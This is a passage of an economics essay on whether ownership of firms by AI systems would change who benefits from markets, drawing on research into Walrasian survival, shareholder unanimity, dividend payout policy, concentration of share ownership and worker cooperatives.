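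How inputs are distributed can determine who survives, even in a perfectly competitive economy. *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival* (Coles and Hammond, 1993) models an economy of farmers who have the same technology and differ only in how much land they own. In a version with invented numbers, there are 100 farmers and 150 units of land. Fifty farmers own three units each, and the other fifty own none. Growing one unit of grain takes one unit of land and one unit of labour. Each farmer can supply two units of labour and needs one unit of grain to survive.

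The land could give everyone 1.5 units of grain. But it provides full-time work for only 75 people, so competition for jobs pushes the wage down to half a unit of grain per unit of labour, just enough to live on. The landowners get 2.5 units each from rent and work. Of the landless farmers, 25 find jobs and get one unit each, and the other 25 starve. No farm makes an economic profit, and the outcome is Pareto efficient, since any grain for the starving would have to come from somebody else.

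Coles and Hammond conclude that such deaths are not a market failure in any normal sense. They argue that the standard theory overlooks them by assuming that everyone could survive without trading. Arrow and Debreu explicitly made a related assumption, that for an equilibrium to exist, each person must have an asset, or be able to do some kind of work, that has a positive price. They expected useful labour to meet this condition in many real situations. If machines ever did all work so cheaply that human labour had no price, people without assets would not meet it and would be in the same position as the landless farmers.

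### Why an AI owner might still want the bakery to bake

In the budget equation, firm j's production plan affects an owner only through the term αᵢⱼ(p·yⱼ). If the firm is too small to change any price, a larger profit lets every owner buy more of whatever they want. An AI system that cares only about computing would want its bakery to bake the most profitable bread, because it can spend the profit on computing.

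Economists call this Fisher separation, after Irving Fisher. Suppose a firm can choose between a project that pays $100 today and one that pays $110 next year, and the interest rate is 5%. Even an impatient owner would choose the $110, because it is worth about $104.76 today and she can borrow that much against it and spend it now. A patient owner would choose the same project and wait. The two owners agree about what the firm should do even though they want to consume at different times.

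So if firms take prices as given and markets are complete, the owner's identity affects what the economy produces through demand. The AI-owned bakery follows the same plan as a human-owned one. In the food and computing example, with an AI owner, $60 of spending goes to computing, so the economy as a whole makes less food. Premise 1, that competition makes firms maximize profit, still holds when the owner changes.

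The agreement among owners is quite robust as long as firms are small. Hart's *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies* (1979) starts from the known result that the owners of a perfectly competitive firm all want maximum profit when markets are complete, meaning that people can trade every good for every date and circumstance. It shows that even when markets are incomplete, shareholders will want the firm to maximize the net market value of its shares if each firm is negligible relative to the economy. Grossman and Stiglitz also found that price-taking is essential. Even if investors can already reproduce a firm's pattern of returns by combining other securities, the firm must also treat the prices of those patterns as given.

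If demand is what matters, people could also lose out even if they own everything. Hadfield and Koh consider AI systems that shop for people but misjudge what those people want. If people own all 100 units of energy but their AI shoppers spend $10 on computing that nobody asked for, people get 90 units of food. Such mistakes can also distort prices, so that firms no longer learn what people want. Hadfield and Koh think the effect on prices disappears if each consumer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But many copies of one AI model might well make the same mistake.

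Perrier derives a limit on the harm to a person whose AI delegate spends her budget. The delegate's error on a bundle is the difference between the score it gives the bundle and her welfare from it, measured on the same scale. Under some technical conditions, her loss is at most twice the largest error, in either direction, on any bundle within her budget. If the delegate never misjudges a bundle by more than $5, she loses at most $10. The limit doesn't apply to an AI owner that spends its own money, because such an owner isn't trying to serve her.

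### When a firm can set its own price

Fisher separation fails if a firm has market power. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) gives the example of a General Motors shareholder who also buys cars. She may favour lower car prices even if they reduce profit.

Suppose a town has one water company. Each unit of water costs the company $20 to supply, and it sells 100,000 units minus 1,000 for every dollar in the price per unit. It makes the most profit at a price of $60, when it sells 40,000 units and earns $1.6 million. If it cuts the price to $59, its profit falls by only $1,000, while the buyers gain $40,500. A resident who owns 1% of the shares and buys 1% of the water would lose $10 in profit and gain $405 as a customer, so she would vote for the cut. If the residents owned the whole company in proportion to their use of water, they would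 do best with a price of $20 and no profit.

An AI owner that used no water would prefer $60, but so would a pensioner in another town. An AI system that needed a lot of water to cool its computers would side with the residents. In this case, an owner's preference depends on whether it buys from the firm, and being human matters only because people tend to buy what people need.

Owning many firms at once creates a different problem. Hart and Zingales point out that shareholders with diversified portfolios care about the combined value of their firms, so managers who serve them might exploit joint monopoly power without any formal agreement. In a model by the economist Azar, formally separate firms behave like a single firm if all shareholders hold the whole market. An AI system that owned every water company in a country would have the same incentive. But human shareholders who held the whole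 market would at least be customers too, and Azar's model allows for their interests as consumers and workers.

Hart and Zingales are mainly interested in a different objection to profit maximization, which is that shareholders are ordinary people with ethical concerns. In their model, a firm chooses between a clean action and a dirty one that does damage d to outsiders. A shareholder who puts weight λ on the damage, between zero and one, votes for the clean action if

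π(clean) > π(dirty) − λd,

where π is profit. The size of her shareholding cancels out. If the dirty action earns $100 million and does $30 million of damage, and the clean one earns $90 million, she votes for the clean action when λ is above one third. A shareholder with λ = 0 always votes for the more profitable action.

This gives human ownership a limited role that the welfare theorems leave out. Hart and Zingales assume that people care about the damage only when they feel responsible for the decision, and that they will happily hold shares in a dirty company if they had no part in the choice. Human owners who never vote on such questions would therefore not restrain the firm. The argument also does not apply when owners can deal with the problem separately. The firm can leave charitable giving to its shareholders, for example, because they can donate their dividends. But it may be much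 cheaper for a shop to stop selling high-capacity gun magazines than for its shareholders to spend the profits on gun control.

An AI owner might have any value of λ, depending on how its developers trained it. One with λ = 1 would choose the clean action more often than most people would. The risk is that nobody can be sure of its λ in advance, whereas a large group of human shareholders probably includes many who care somewhat about other people.

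### Taking from non-human owners

The second theorem concerns distribution, which *Welfare Economics* calls the first theorem's most troubling omission. Under stricter conditions than the first theorem requires, a government can reach almost any Pareto efficient outcome by making suitable lump-sum transfers and then leaving the rest to competitive markets. The size of a lump-sum transfer does not depend on anything the payer or recipient does.

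In the food and computing example, the government could take 40 of the AI system's 60 units of energy and give them to people. People would then have 80 units of food and the AI system 20 units of computing. If the government took all 60, people would have 100 units of food, just as if they had owned the energy from the start. In theory, then, people do not need to own anything if they receive large enough transfers from those who do.

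The form of the transfer matters a lot. If the government taxes the energy that the AI system sells, the AI system can use the energy to produce its own computing and pay no tax. A charge on the amount it owns is harder to avoid. In Coles and Hammond's farming economy, redistributing land keeps everyone alive whenever there is physically enough food, and so does an equal payment to each person funded by an income tax. Food subsidies save nobody, which makes sense in the numerical version, where a starving farmer has no income and cannot buy even very cheap grain.

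The stricter conditions include convexity, which roughly means that firms have no economies of scale. Firms whose costs fall as their AI agents learn would violate it. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026), a companion paper on the second theorem, adds conditions that matter when AI systems take part in the economy. Among other things, someone has to settle which systems count, and the authorities have to be able to check that the intended outcome has come about. Some rights may also be impossible to replace with money or goods, so transfers alone would not make up for losing them.

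Perrier also notes that AI systems may copy themselves, merge or split, which makes it hard to say who a given owner is. This would complicate taxation, because a charge of $1 million on each AI owner is a lump sum only if the number of owners is fixed. Two owners could halve their combined bill by merging.

Perrier is especially concerned with economies in which at least one AI system is much more capable than the institutions that govern it. The second theorem assumes that the government can collect the transfer. People who own the energy already have their income and don't need that assumption to hold. People who depend on transfers need a government that can keep taking energy from an owner that may be able to hide it from the tax office.

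## How do profits reach people, and which people?

In Arrow and Debreu's model, every dollar of profit goes straight into some owner's budget. In a real company, the profit belongs to the company until its directors decide to pay some of it out. A shareholder who wants money before then has to sell shares to somebody else. She can spend the cash from either source, but only a payout takes money out of the company.

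### Payouts and sales

Suppose a company has $100 of equity and earns 10% on it each year, which is also what investors could earn elsewhere at equal risk. It pays out 40% of its earnings, so the first dividend is $4, and it reinvests the other $6. The equity, the earnings and the dividend then all grow by 6% a year. When investors require a return of r, a dividend that starts at D next year and grows at rate g forever is worth D/(r − g) today. Here that comes to

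4/(0.10 − 0.06) = $100.

Now suppose the company pays nothing for 50 years. Its equity grows by 10% a year instead of 6% and reaches a book value of $100 × 1.10⁵⁰, or about $11,739. That is still worth $100 today, provided the company eventually pays it out. Its owners receive no income from it during those 50 years, and none afterward if it never pays out.

Any one owner can avoid the wait by selling shares. If she starts with the whole company and sells $4 of shares after the first year, $4.24 after the second and so on, she gets the same cash as dividends would have paid. After 50 years she still holds about 15.7% of the shares, worth about $1,842, which is what the whole company would have been worth if it had paid dividends. Economists call these sales homemade dividends.

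Her cash came from the buyers, though. The company has not sent anybody a cent, so its shareholders, past and present, have only passed money among themselves. The buyers paid because they expected something later. If P₀ is today's price and D₁ and P₁ are next year's dividend and price, then

P₀ = (D₁ + P₁)/(1 + r).

Next year's price depends in the same way on the dividend and price of the year after. Continuing to year T gives

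P₀ = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + … + (D_T + P_T)/(1 + r)^T.

If the company pays nothing through year T, today's share price depends entirely on the price in year T. At a 10% annual return, a price of $100 today requires a price of $11,739 in year 50 and about $1.4 million in year 100. Buyers who knew that the company would never pay could only hope to sell to other buyers. The cash must eventually come out, whether through company payouts, a takeover or a liquidation. *Corporate Payout Policy* (DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Skinner, 2008), a survey of the research, likewise holds that "homemade dividends", which shareholders create by selling shares, do not replace the need for eventual payouts.

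### When dividends make no difference

A famous theorem seems to contradict this. In 1961, Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani proved that, under certain assumptions, a company's dividend policy does not affect the value of its shares.

Let X be the cash the company earns this year, I the amount it has decided to invest, D the dividend, and V the value of the company after it has paid the dividend and made the investment. If D is more than X − I, the company has to sell new shares for the difference. The new shareholders get shares worth exactly what they paid, so the old shareholders have

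D + V − [D − (X − I)] = V + X − I.

The size of the dividend doesn't change how much the shareholders have. The $100 company earns $10, invests $6 and is then worth $106. If it pays a $4 dividend, its shareholders have $4 in cash and $106 in shares, for a total of $110. If it pays out all $10, it has to sell $6 of new shares to finance the investment, and the old shareholders have $10 in cash and $100 in shares, which is also $110.

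In *MM, Coase, and Corporate Finance*, DeAngelo and Karpoff (2026) list the essential premises of the result. The company's investment does not change with its financial decisions, there are no taxes, and share prices reflect all information, including what only insiders know. Investors trade without costs and are too small to move prices, and the company has no monopoly over the kind of security it sells. DeAngelo and Karpoff add that the result also assumes there are no agency costs, because managers with more cash may invest it differently.

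*The Irrelevance of the MM Dividend Irrelevance Theorem* (DeAngelo and DeAngelo, 2006) made a more basic objection. The theorem's premises force the company to distribute all of X − I, its earnings minus its investment, every year. The equation has no term for cash that managers keep, so the theorem compares different ways of paying everything out and cannot show that low payouts are harmless. *Payout Policy Pedagogy* (DeAngelo and DeAngelo, 2007) proposed that business schools stop building on the theorem and teach "full payout" as the rule for managers instead.

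Magni, in *Relevance or irrelevance of retention for dividend policy irrelevance*, replied that dividend policy can be irrelevant even if the company keeps cash. On this view, the key assumption concerns net present value, which is what a use of money adds after allowing for the return that investors require. Suppose investors require 10% and the company keeps $4 for a year. If it earns 10% and then pays out $4.40, the shareholders have lost nothing. If it earns only 5%, they get $4.20, which is worth about $3.82 today. If it never pays, they have lost the whole $4. Magni's argument therefore holds only if the company eventually pays out the cash.

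### What managers do with the money

The economist John Lintner interviewed managers at 28 companies for a 1956 paper and found that they moved dividends gradually toward a target share of earnings. His model is

Dₜ − Dₜ₋₁ = c(τEₜ − Dₜ₋₁),

where E is earnings, τ is the target share and c is the speed of adjustment. Suppose the $100 company's earnings jump from $10 to $15, so that its target dividend rises from $4 to $6. If c is 0.74, it raises the dividend by $1.48 in the first year. If c is 0.37, it raises it by only 74 cents.

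Those two speeds are medians from *Payout policy in the 21st century* (Brav, Graham and colleagues, 2005), the higher for roughly 1950–1964 and the lower for 1984–2002. Brav and colleagues also surveyed 384 financial executives. Among those whose companies paid dividends, 94% tried to avoid cutting them, and 65% would raise outside money before cutting them. Some described selling assets, laying off many employees or passing up profitable projects to protect the dividend. Repurchases were much easier to cut, and companies made them with whatever money was left after investment.

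A shareholder can therefore rely on an existing dividend more than on a new one. But many companies have never paid a dividend, and those that do still decide how much to keep. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), Jensen argued that managers tend to keep too much free cash flow, which he defined as the cash left after a company funds all projects with a positive net present value. Paying it out shrinks the resources that managers control and makes them more likely to need outside capital later, when investors would examine their plans. Managers also often gain from growth, since their pay tends to rise with sales and a growing company has more promotions to offer.

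Jensen's main example was the American oil industry. After crude prices rose tenfold in the 1970s, the industry had too much capacity and a great deal of cash. The ten largest oil companies together had cash flows of $48.5 billion in 1984. The industry kept spending heavily on exploration, although one analyst estimated that its finds were worth from less than 60 cents to 90 cents per dollar spent. Oil companies also bought unrelated businesses, including a retailer (Mobil) and a maker of office equipment (Exxon). Jensen counts these among the least successful acquisitions of the decade, though he notes that they at least paid cash to the acquired companies' shareholders.

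A cleaner test would give companies money without changing their prospects. In *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994) studied eleven companies that had won or settled a lawsuit and received cash unrelated to their investment opportunities. In the study's 1993 version, they concluded that the managers mostly behaved as if they wanted the company to survive and stay independent with themselves in charge. Eleven companies is a very small sample, but the result fits Jensen's theory better than it fits Miller and Modigliani's premises.

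Keeping cash can also be sensible. Microsoft held a large reserve partly in case it lost its legal battles. After resolving many of them in 2004, it announced plans to distribute $75 billion over four years, according to DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Skinner. Most executives also don't say they pay out cash to discipline themselves. In the survey by Brav and colleagues, only 13% of dividend payers called this an important reason for dividends, though managers may not be the best source on this.

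Jensen also cites a study of 12 large companies whose managers tried to maximize "corporate wealth", meaning the cash, credit and other purchasing power at their disposal. Any human or AI manager with projects to finance has a reason to do the same.

### What makes companies pay

Shareholders usually cannot order a dividend, but they can vote out directors who refuse to pay one. Courts can order one but rarely do. In 1919, the Michigan Supreme Court made Henry Ford's company pay a special dividend of about $19 million after the Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued for it.

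Takeovers put more pressure on managers. If a company wastes cash, its shares trade below what they would be worth under better management, so a buyer can profit by taking control and paying the cash out. Jensen put the gains to shareholders from three oil mergers at over $17 billion. Even the threat of a takeover could push managers to pay out cash. Phillips and Unocal each spent more than $4 billion buying back a large part of their own shares when they faced hostile bidders.

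Many of these deals relied on debt. A manager who raises the dividend can cut it later, but one who borrows to repurchase shares must pay the interest or risk bankruptcy. When companies exchanged debt for common shares, their share prices rose by an average of 21.9% in two days, according to studies that Jensen summarizes. Debt restrains managers in this way only if the company hands the borrowed money to shareholders, because borrowing to build something gives managers more to spend. *Free Cash Flow and Stockholder Gains in Going Private Transactions* (1989) examined 263 deals from 1980 to 1987 in which investors took listed companies private, and found a significant link between undistributed cash flow and the decision to go private.

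Activist investors buy a modest stake in a company and campaign for changes. In early 2013, the hedge fund manager David Einhorn publicly pressed Apple to share more of its $137 billion in cash with shareholders, and that April Apple more than doubled its planned payouts, to $100 billion. Other shareholders also wanted larger payouts, so Einhorn was not solely responsible for the increase.

Some tax rules encourage companies to pay out profits, while others discourage it. American real estate investment trusts must distribute at least 90% of their taxable income to keep their tax status, and companies that retain profits beyond their reasonable needs to spare shareholders income tax face a penalty tax. The United States also has a 1% tax on net share repurchases, which S&P Dow Jones Indices (2025) estimates cut the operating earnings of large companies by 0.36% in the third quarter of 2025.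 Ordinary tax changes seem to matter less. After Congress reduced taxes on dividends in 2003, more than two thirds of the executives Brav and colleagues surveyed said the cut would probably or definitely not affect their dividend decisions.

Except for the tax rules, all of this depends on shareholders wanting cash. Owners that never consume might elect directors who retain all the profits.

### A trillion dollars of buybacks and a building boom

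Large American companies pay out a lot to shareholders. The 500 or so companies in the S&P 500 repurchased a record $1.02 trillion of their own shares in the 12 months to September 2025, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P 500 Q3 2025 Buybacks Post Modest 6.2% Gain to $249.0 Billion* (2025). In the 12 months to June, they paid $654 billion in dividends, which brought total dividends and repurchases for that period to $1.65 trillion, according to the previous quarter's release.

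Payouts to shareholders have grown much faster than profits. *Why Are Corporate Payouts So High in the 2000s?* (Kahle and Stulz, 2020) found that average annual payouts by listed industrial companies, adjusted for inflation, were more than three times larger in 2000–2019 than in 1971–1999. Higher corporate income explained 37% of the increase, and the rest came from companies paying out a larger share of their income.

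Without payouts, managers would have controlled far more money. *Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity* (DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz, 2004) calculates that if the 25 largest long-standing dividend payers had never paid dividends, by 2002 they would have held $1.8 trillion in cash, or 51% of their assets, instead of $160 billion.

Shareholders and lenders together take less out of companies than gross payouts suggest, because companies often raise new money while they pay. Farre-Mensa, Michaely and Schmalz found in *Financing Payouts* that 43% of companies that make payouts also raise capital in the same year. New capital, mostly debt, finances 31% of all payouts. The cash a shareholder receives may therefore come from a bank or bondholder, whom the company has to repay from later profits.

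Payouts also don't necessarily reduce investment across the economy, since shareholders can put the money into other companies. In *Does Share Repurchase Legalization Really Harm Corporate Investments?* (2025), Tobin and Wang study what happens when countries allow share buybacks and conclude that buybacks appear to raise corporate investment.

*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that AI spending had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. The $3 trillion is Bloomberg's count of future commitments by Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, including leases of up to 30 years. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that Alphabet plans capital spending of up to $205 billion in 2026 and Meta up to $145 billion.

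In company accounts, free cash flow usually means cash from operations minus all capital spending, wise or not. Jensen's definition subtracts only the money needed for worthwhile projects, so shareholders can't tell from a negative figure in the accounts whether managers are investing well. If $100 spent on data centers creates $150 of value, shareholders should be glad to wait for it. If it creates only $75, as some oil exploration did, they would be better off with the cash. Outside shareholders at Meta and Alphabet can do little in either case, because the founders hold shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin together do at Alphabet.

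A high share price can also discourage payouts. *max EPS Payout Policy* presents a theory in which managers try to maximize earnings per share. Suppose a company has 100 shares, earns $2 per share, and has a spare $100. If its shares cost $100 each, it can repurchase one, which raises earnings per share to about $2.02. Buying a bond that pays 4% would raise earnings per share to $2.04, so the manager buys the bond instead of returning the cash to shareholders. If the shares cost only $10 each, the company can repurchase ten, which raises earnings per share to about $2.22, more than the bond would. On this theory, companies that investors value highly for their growth never return cash.

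### Who holds the shares

The profits a company pays out go to its shareholders, and many people own no shares. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock, according to Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, though that percentage has been falling. Most people who do own stock own little. Trammell puts the Gini coefficient for holdings of listed shares at well over 0.9, on a scale where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. The coefficient is 0.75 for all American wealth and 0.42 for income before redistribution.

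The Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, which divide household wealth by group, show a similar pattern. In recent years, the richest tenth of American households have held roughly nine tenths of the stock that households own, and the richest 1% have held about half. The poorer half of households have held about 1%, so if companies pay American households $100 of their profits, about $1 goes to the poorer half. Any wealth these households have is mostly in other forms. Trammell estimates that real estate makes up about half of what they own, and a family home does not give its owner a share of company profits.

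Steven Rosenthal and Theo Burke estimated in *Who's Left to Tax?* (2020) that foreigners held about 40% of American corporate equity in 2019, retirement plans and accounts about 30%, taxable American accounts about a quarter, and nonprofits about 5%. Governments are large shareholders in some other countries. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, found in *Owners of the World's Listed Companies* (2019) that the public sector held about 14% of the value of listed companies worldwide. A government or foundation can spend its dividends on people who own no shares.

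Pension funds reach people further down the income scale, but not everyone with a pension gains when profits rise. Savers do gain if their retirement accounts are invested in shares. In a traditional pension plan, the employer promises a fixed amount, so a retired teacher is more like a lender than a shareholder and gets the same check whether the fund's shares do well or badly. Her employer, or the taxpayers behind it, must make up any shortfall and can often contribute less after good years.

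The statistics on listed shares also exclude a growing part of the economy. Trammell reports that private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. He attributes this largely to the importance of intangible assets, such as secret technology. Outsiders can't easily value these assets, and describing them publicly may reduce their value. Large investors can investigate a company themselves, so they will pay more for it than small investors would. The founders, early employees and private funds then collect the gains from the company's fastest growth. Trammell thinks AI might reverse the trend by making intangible assets easier to value, or by pooling small savings more cheaply, but he expects the rich to keep some advantage.

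### Who casts the votes

Even people who own shares usually hold them through several organizations. Suppose a nurse saves for retirement in an index fund, which buys shares of every company on a given list. Her employer's plan offers the fund, an asset manager runs it, and a custodian bank keeps its shares. In the United States, the company's register usually lists a nominee of the central securities depository as the holder. When the company pays a dividend, the cash passes down this chain to the fund, less fees, and the fund normally reinvests it for her until she retires.

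A fund's profits pass through to its investors, but the asset manager normally decides how to vote the fund's shares, and investors may never learn that there was a vote. This concentrates residual control of companies much more than the residual claim on their profits. In *The Specter of the Giant Three*, Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst (2019) calculated that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the largest managers of index funds, cast about a quarter of the votes at companies in the S&P 500. Some managers now let clients choose among voting policies, which gives them back a little of the control.

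An asset manager also has little incentive to study each vote. If it charges 0.05% of assets a year and a better board adds $1 million to the value of its clients' shares, the manager earns another $500 a year. It might hold shares in thousands of companies, each with several questions on the ballot. Many managers have therefore bought recommendations from proxy advisers, firms that research the questions and suggest how to vote.

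Some asset managers are now turning to AI to help decide how to vote their clients' shares. In January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan's asset management arm would stop using proxy advisers for American companies and rely on an in-house AI system called Proxy IQ, which analyzes data from more than 3,000 company meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers. The gains still belong to the clients, but these votes elect the directors who decide whether to pay a dividend. If portfolio managers routinely accept the recommendations, an AI system could in practice choose the board that supervises an AI manager.

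## What changes when customers or workers own the firm?

Some firms belong directly to the people who work there or buy from them, so their profit reaches people without passing through funds and custodians. The members of a worker cooperative choose its managers, usually with one vote each, and share what it earns. A mutual belongs to its customers, such as the policyholders of an insurer or the savers and borrowers of a building society, a British lender that takes deposits and finances houses. Both forms compete in the same markets as ordinary companies, so economists can compare them with those companies to see how much a firm's conduct depends on who owns it.

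A firm will probably behave differently when its customers or workers own it. Workers care about their pay and jobs as well as profit, and customers, such as the residents who owned their town's water company, care about prices.

### A firm that maximizes income per worker

The best-known theory of worker ownership predicts that it would serve customers badly. It comes from *The Firm in Illyria* (Ward, 1977), a paper that first appeared in 1958, when Yugoslavia was experimenting with worker-managed firms. Ward assumed that members share the firm's income equally and want the highest income for each person who stays, whatever happens to anyone they expel. Let p be the price of the product, q(L) the output of L workers, and F the fixed costs, such as rent. Income per worker is

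y = (p·q(L) − F)/L.

Membership is at its best size when a small change in L no longer raises y. As Olgin and Kirman show in *When Does Privatization Work*, this happens when

p·q′(L) = y.

The left side is the revenue that one more worker would bring in, and the right side is the equal share that this worker would take. An investor-owned firm instead hires until the revenue from one more worker equals the market wage. Differentiating the cooperative's condition with respect to the price gives

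dL/dp = F/(p²·L·q″(L)).

Each extra worker adds less output than the one before, so q″ is negative, and employment falls when the price rises.

Suppose a factory makes 100√L tables a week and pays $100,000 a week in rent, and the market wage is $1,000 a week.

| Price of a table | Owners | Workers | Tables per week | Weekly income per worker | Profit to investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | Workers | 100 | 1,000 | $1,000 | none |
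| $200 | Investors | 100 | 1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| $250 | Workers | 64 | 800 | $1,562.50 | none |
| $250 | Investors | 156 | 1,250 | $1,000 | $56,250 |

When the price rises to $250, all 100 members could stay and earn $1,500 each. But the last member brings in only about $1,250, so the others would gain if he left. Income per member is highest with 64 members, who each earn $62.50 more than if everyone had stayed. Customers get 200 fewer tables when they want more. The cooperative would also respond oddly to higher rent. At a price of $200, a 10% increase would lead it to take on 21 more members to share the cost.

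Putterman (2006), in *Labor-Managed Firms*, gives several reasons why real cooperatives might not do this. They can change working hours instead of membership, or move people from one product to another. Members may also refuse to vote for expulsions if they could be among those expelled. If the table factory drew lots to decide who left, each member would have a 64% chance of gaining $62.50 a week and a 36% chance of going from $1,500 a week to $1,000 at a job elsewhere. On average, a member would lose $140 a week by voting yes.

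Putterman also cites a proof by the economist Jacques Drèze that the two kinds of firm behave identically in the very long run, when new firms can enter and every firm can adjust all its inputs. In the example, new table factories would open until the price fell back to $200, at which both kinds employ 100 people.

Worker-run firms may also invest too little. Yugoslav workers had a right to their firm's current revenue but lost it when they left. Suppose a machine costs $1,000 per worker and returns $150 a year for ten years. A worker who stays all ten years gets back $1,500, but one who retires in five gets $750 and would rather have the $1,000 as pay. Economists call this the horizon problem. It disappears if departing members can sell their place at a price that reflects the machine's remaining value, but Putterman notes that such markets are rare and work imperfectly.

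### What cooperatives did when prices rose

Craig and Pencavel (1992), in *The Behavior of Worker Cooperatives*, tested these ideas on 41 plywood mills in Washington State, using data for every second year from 1968 to 1986. Eleven mills were cooperatives. The other 30 were investor-owned, 21 with unions and nine without. No mill was large enough to influence the price of plywood. Craig and Pencavel measured each mill against its own average, so lasting differences between mills do not affect the results. The table converts their estimates into responses to a 10% rise in the price of plywood.

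| Type of mill | Hourly pay | Hours per worker | Employment | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | +9.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +9.1% |
| Investor-owned, union | +1.9% | +3.7% | +7.0% | +18.2% |
| Investor-owned, no union | −0.2% | +7.3% | +6.1% | +15.1% |

The cooperatives put nearly the whole price increase into pay and hardly changed employment. The unionized mills mostly hired more people and worked them longer. The cooperatives' output rose, so Ward's perverse response did not occur, but it rose only half as much as in the unionized mills. The figures for non-union mills are very imprecise because they rest on only 37 observations.

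This pattern protects workers when prices fall, since the same estimates imply that a cooperative cuts pay instead of jobs. It is worse for builders, because when they want more plywood, a cooperative raises its output by less than a conventional firm would.

Putterman reports a later estimate by Craig and Pencavel that the cooperatives produced 6–14% more than conventional mills from the same inputs. Craig and Pencavel also found membership extremely profitable, judging by the cooperatives' share prices. Even so, some members sold their firms to private owners and became employees.

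In *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms*, Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi (2006) studied Italy, where worker cooperatives are unusually common. They combined company accounts with social security records for 1982–1994, covering about 2,000 cooperatives and over 150,000 capitalist workplaces. Cooperative workers earned 15–16% less than similar workers in capitalist firms, even counting dividends. People who join cooperatives might have earned less anyway, so Pencavel and colleagues also compared the same people's pay before and after moving between the two kinds of firm, and still found a 14% gap.

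In Ward's model, a cooperative's members earn at least the market wage, so the finding that they earned less goes against it. Pencavel and colleagues suggest that members may accept lower pay because their jobs are safer or because they value a say in running the firm. Cooperatives also did not have to pay the minimum rates in union contracts at the time. The law required them to put at least 20% of each year's net revenue into reserves, which may also have lowered pay. Departing members got back what they had contributed but no share of the reserves, so the firm could earn money that its owners never received.

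When demand changed, Italian cooperatives differed from capitalist firms in the same way as the plywood mills did, but by much less. When sales were 10% above trend, pay rose by about 1% in cooperatives and by 0.3–0.5% in capitalist firms. Employment rose by about 2.7% in cooperatives and 3.8% in capitalist firms. Both kinds of firm increased their use of capital by about 2%.

### Do worker-owned firms survive?

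Evidence from Uruguay suggests that worker-managed firms are no more likely to fail than conventional ones, even if they keep everyone on in a slump. In *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?*, Burdín (2013) followed 29,125 firms that opened there between 1997 and 2009, including 223 worker-managed ones. By the end of the study, 40% of the worker-managed firms and 53% of the conventional firms had closed.

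Very small firms close often, and Uruguayan law requires at least six members to start a cooperative, so the raw comparison favors cooperatives. Burdín adjusted for each firm's initial size, starting wages, industry and year of founding, and found that worker-managed firms had a 25% lower risk of closing at any age. The risk was 29% lower when he also dropped firms with fewer than six workers and allowed for the payroll tax that cooperatives do not pay on their members' wages. If 10% of conventional firms closed in a year, about 7% of comparable worker-managed firms would.

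The advantage came from services, where the risk was 46% lower. Manufacturing and transport showed no significant difference. This fits the view that worker ownership does best where a firm needs little capital.

Burdín links the higher survival to steadier employment. Burdin and Dean (2009), in *New evidence on wages and employment in worker cooperatives*, also found that Uruguayan cooperatives adjusted pay and jobs in ways broadly consistent with the Italian and American results. The evidence is less consistent on pay than on jobs. Alves, Burdín and colleagues surveyed all of Uruguay's worker cooperatives and found that both pay and employment varied less over time than in similar conventional firms. In the plywood mills, however, pay varied more than in conventional firms.

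None of these researchers could assign owners to firms at random. People start more cooperatives in recessions, and an enthusiastic group of founders might have kept a conventional firm alive too. Comparing workers who switch employers, as in Italy, removes fixed differences between workers but not between firms. A better test is to compare the same firm before and after a change of owners, which has happened quite often at mutuals.

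### Insurers and credit unions

Mutual insurers earn less profit on their capital than stock companies, which are insurers with shareholders. In 2018, property and casualty mutuals earned a 6.3% return on capital, compared with 9.2% for stock companies, according to *The 2019 Mutual Factor* (2019), a report by NAMIC, the mutuals' American trade association. Mutuals also hold more capital for each dollar of premiums. NAMIC's *The 2018 Mutual Factor* (2018) puts the 2017 figure at $1.89 for mutuals and $1.64 for other insurers. Multiplying these returns and capital ratios, which come from different years, suggests that mutuals made about 12 cents of profit per dollar of premiums and other insurers about 15 cents.

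The missing 3 cents could be reaching customers or being lost to inefficiency. NAMIC, the mutual insurers' trade association, says that policyholders benefit through dividends and lower prices, and that mutuals pay out about eight times as large a share of premiums in dividends as other insurers do. But it has an interest in this explanation, and inefficient management would also lower profits.

Born, Gentry and colleagues, in *Organizational Form and Insurance Company Performance*, provide more independent evidence from eight lines of American insurance between 1984 and 1991. Stock companies were more likely than mutuals to cut back unprofitable business, so customers in unprofitable markets were less likely to lose their insurer if it was a mutual. But stock companies also paid out a larger share of their premiums in claims. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that mutuals charge less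 for the same cover, although stock companies may have had riskier customers, and claims do not include the dividends that mutuals pay their customers.

American credit unions take deposits and make loans as banks do, but they belong to their depositors. They usually pay somewhat more on savings than commercial banks and charge less for car loans. However, they pay no federal income tax, while a bank pays 21%. If each earns $100 before tax, the credit union has $100 to add to its reserves or return to its members, and the bank has $79. Part of the gap in rates therefore comes from the tax exemption.

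### When building societies became banks

A 1986 law allowed British building societies to convert into banks with shareholders. Between 1989 and 2000, ten of the 15 largest converted or sold themselves to another lender, taking about 80% of the industry's assets with them. Their members voted for the change and received windfalls. This comes close to the ideal test of how ownership matters, because the lenders changed owners but kept their branches, customers and brands.

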